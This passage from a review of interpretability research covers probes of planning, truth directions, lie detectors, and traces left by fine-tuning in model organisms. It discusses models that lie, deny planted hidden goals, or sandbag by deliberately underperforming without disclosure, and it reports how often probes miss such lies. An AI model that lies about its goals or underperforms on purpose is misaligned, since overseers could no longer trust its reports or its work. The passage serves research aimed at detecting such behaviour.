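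A language model may also represent which move is best and still choose another. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a 5 × 5 grid where the player sees only adjacent cells and remembers earlier ones. They scored each move by how far it would leave the player from the goal, based on the part of the map seen so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, a linear probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. On a simulated shopping site, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

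These figures depend on how much of the computation the probe does itself. Luo and colleagues compared the probe with a rule that ignores walls, and the probe did better where the player had to take a detour. A stricter baseline would be a probe given the player's position, the goal and the known walls, because the known part of the map was also easy to decode.

Adding the probe's own direction to the activations had small and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues therefore compared pairs of situations, such as the same grid with one cell blocked or free, and learned how the activations change when the values of the moves change:

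*edit = B · (desired change in the values)*

The matrix B is the best linear fit to these natural changes. Edits using B shifted the model's preferences more reliably, mostly in later layers. Using the probe to decide when to apply them raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward on the shopping site from 0.358 to 0.452. Similarly, in Rayworld, edits along a probe's direction failed and an inverse map worked.

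Planning may also occur in ordinary text, and rhyme is a convenient way to test for it. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it". A model can improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it can choose "rabbit" first and write the line to end with that word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts only the second as planning, and requires that a representation of the future word influence the words before it. Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" before it begins the second line.

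*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested more than ten open models. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But when Ma and Rui patched in the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). The other models kept using the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar split between smaller models. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

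In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break account for about 90% of the effect. The line break may therefore hold only the sound to match, not a word the model has already chosen. Some of the structure that can be decoded from the maze and Sokoban networks can also be decoded from language models, but the evidence that language models' decisions depend on it comes from only a few models and kinds of edit.

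### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied short statements such as "Paris is in France", which are easy to label as true or false. With probes and interventions, they found evidence that large language models represent the truth of such statements along a direction. Their simplest method subtracts one average from another:

*truth direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false ones*

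The further a new statement's activation lies along this direction, the more likely the probe is to call it true.

The meaning of a high probe score depends on the statements. Garg's floors, the scores achievable from wording alone, showed that a probe can add almost nothing on comparisons between numbers. But probes trained on these comparisons also work on Spanish–English translations, where the wording patterns fail. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations also cope with negated translations, scoring 0.96 to 0.99 where Garg puts the floor at 0.50. The probes must be using information that the wording does not reveal.

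The wording of conversations often reveals much more. Garg also examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. A classifier given only the words scored 0.92 to 0.98, about the same as the probes.

### False statements and lies

A model can say something false without deceiving anyone, and can deceive without saying anything false.

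| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No |
| Lie | Usually | Yes |
| Line spoken in the role of a flat-earther | Yes | Depends on whose beliefs count |
| Misleading but true statement | No | No |

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. The definition includes such statements even if they happen to be true, excludes misleading statements that the model believes to be true, and does not require an intention to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation already contains the fact, the model states it once researchers remove the incentive to lie, or the model needed the belief to do well in training.

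Role-play is a hard case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can harm users regardless of why the model gave it.

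To find out what eight published probes were reading, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that prefers "[11]" is tracking whether the answer follows instructions. In the other two tests, the false answer is the more likely continuation or matches what a character privately believes. All eight probes failed at least one test, and failures were especially common when the true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction.

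Their own probe passed all three tests. They had trained it on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, so its success on the bracket test is unsurprising and is little evidence of how it would handle confusions they did not test.

### How many lies the probes catch

A detector can have a high overall score and still miss many lies. The score researchers usually report is the chance that the detector ranks a deceptive example above an honest one, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the detector requires choosing a threshold, and it then misses some lies and raises some false alarms.

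*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies that a Llama model told when instructed to lie with lies it told without instruction. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether probes can detect agents that falsify information while using tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations in which the context shows whether a statement is false, then applied the probes to model organisms that deny having a hidden goal.

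| Study and test | Ranking score | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Trends*, instructed lies | 0.90–1.00 | not given | not given |
| *Scaling Trends*, spontaneous lies | 0.53–0.72 | 2–9% | not given |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 0.979 | 56.8% | 2% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 0.979 | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goal | 0.995 | 94% | 3% |

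The contrast between instructed and spontaneous lies matters most for safety, because a probe can detect the instruction itself. But the spontaneous lies in that study were subtle, so the low detection rate may be partly because they were hard to recognize.

In *AgentDecept*, false alarms add up over a long task. If they are independent, an honest run with 20 neutral turns has a 33% chance of at least one alarm at the looser threshold. The researchers also replayed transcripts from Gemini, the acting agent, through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe can therefore reveal what a reader would notice in the text, but not what Gemini believed.

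The hidden-goal test is the best evidence that a probe can read a model's own beliefs. Two model organisms give the same denial, which is a lie from one and honest from the other, so a classifier that sees only the text could do no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, a much more flexible probe than a single direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that removing linear directions one after another only partly removed the signal of deception, which suggests why a more flexible probe might help. But researchers had planted the goals by fine-tuning, which can leave its own traces in a model.

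### Traces of fine-tuning

A model organism comes with a known behaviour, though not with a known mechanism as a compiled model does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms based on seven language models. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some hid a secret word and one had a fondness for cats. The researchers ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web passages and compared the first few tokens:

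*trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before it)*

The trace revealed the planted behaviour even though the passages were unrelated to it. For an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, translating the trace into words gave "culinary", and adding the trace to the activations made the model answer unrelated questions with recipes. An AI agent given these clues and five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 questions and no clues.

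This is probably because all the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so a model can reduce its errors by shifting its activations towards that subject on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the original activations along the direction of the trace. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, and when there were equal amounts of each, the agents largely failed. In one model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs.

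### The same behaviour planted in different ways

An organism might also be easy to read because it shows its behaviour more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from two small language models, using seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. To control for how often the quirks appeared, they adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, usually within six percentage points.

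The methods included training on example conversations, on documents that describe the quirk, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the preference data from the base model's original training. The researchers also trained "student" models on the ordinary outputs of these model organisms. The table shows how often one tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, led an investigator to the quirk.

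| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41% |
| Preference pairs within the original training | 11% |
| Student of an organism trained on conversations | 29% |
| Student of an organism trained on documents | 22% |
| Student of an organism trained on preference pairs | 6% |

Similar behaviour can be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers planted it. Data written specially to teach a quirk tends to have an unnatural style, which may leave its own trace in the trained model. Student models learn the quirk from their teacher model's normal answers, so they may not pick up this trace.

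Which training method was easiest to read depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the tool's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, so the remedy from Minder and colleagues is unreliable. These base models have only about a billion weights, and the quirks are much simpler than deception.

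### Checking whether an organism is realistic

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposes that researchers check more than the planted behaviour. A model organism should show that behaviour when its trigger is present and not otherwise. It should also keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and show no obvious signs of the fine-tuning in its reasoning or activations.

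Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 19 organisms from the Lottery. Some were so damaged that they repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. One tool, the logit lens, revealed more of the quirk in organisms that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so more realistic organisms are not always harder to interpret. In the team's own medical organisms, the direction of the relationship depended on the planted bias. Racial bias was easier to detect in organisms that answered medical questions better, while gender bias was harder to detect in organisms that conversed better.

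Wang and colleagues recommend training on preference pairs and then moving part of the way back to the original model:

*new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · fine-tuned weights*

In one organism biased by patients' age, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak at 0.6. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data, which made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues give the opposite advice, but the medical organisms had almost no readable trace for mixing to remove.

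The checks can detect a damaged model organism, but they are less able to show that it resembles a model that acquired the behaviour naturally. They measure closeness to the original model, and a behaviour that develops over a long period of training may come with many other changes.

### A behaviour that nobody planted

Language models can also develop unwanted behaviours that nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues give as examples deception and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model might, for instance, start doing worse on some tasks during ordinary training without disclosing it, and its developers might be unable to find the cause.

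With a model organism, researchers know which data produced the behaviour and can score a tool by whether it recovers the right answer. Here they would have no known answer to check against. A probe that detects when a model knowingly says something false might catch a false excuse, but it would have nothing to detect if the model did less work without making any claim about its effort.

If the developers had kept a copy of the model from before the change, they could compare its activations with those of the changed model, as Minder and colleagues did. But the difference would also reflect everything else the model learned in that period. Minder and colleagues found few or no readable traces after broad chat training, so a method that works on narrowly trained model organisms may find little here.
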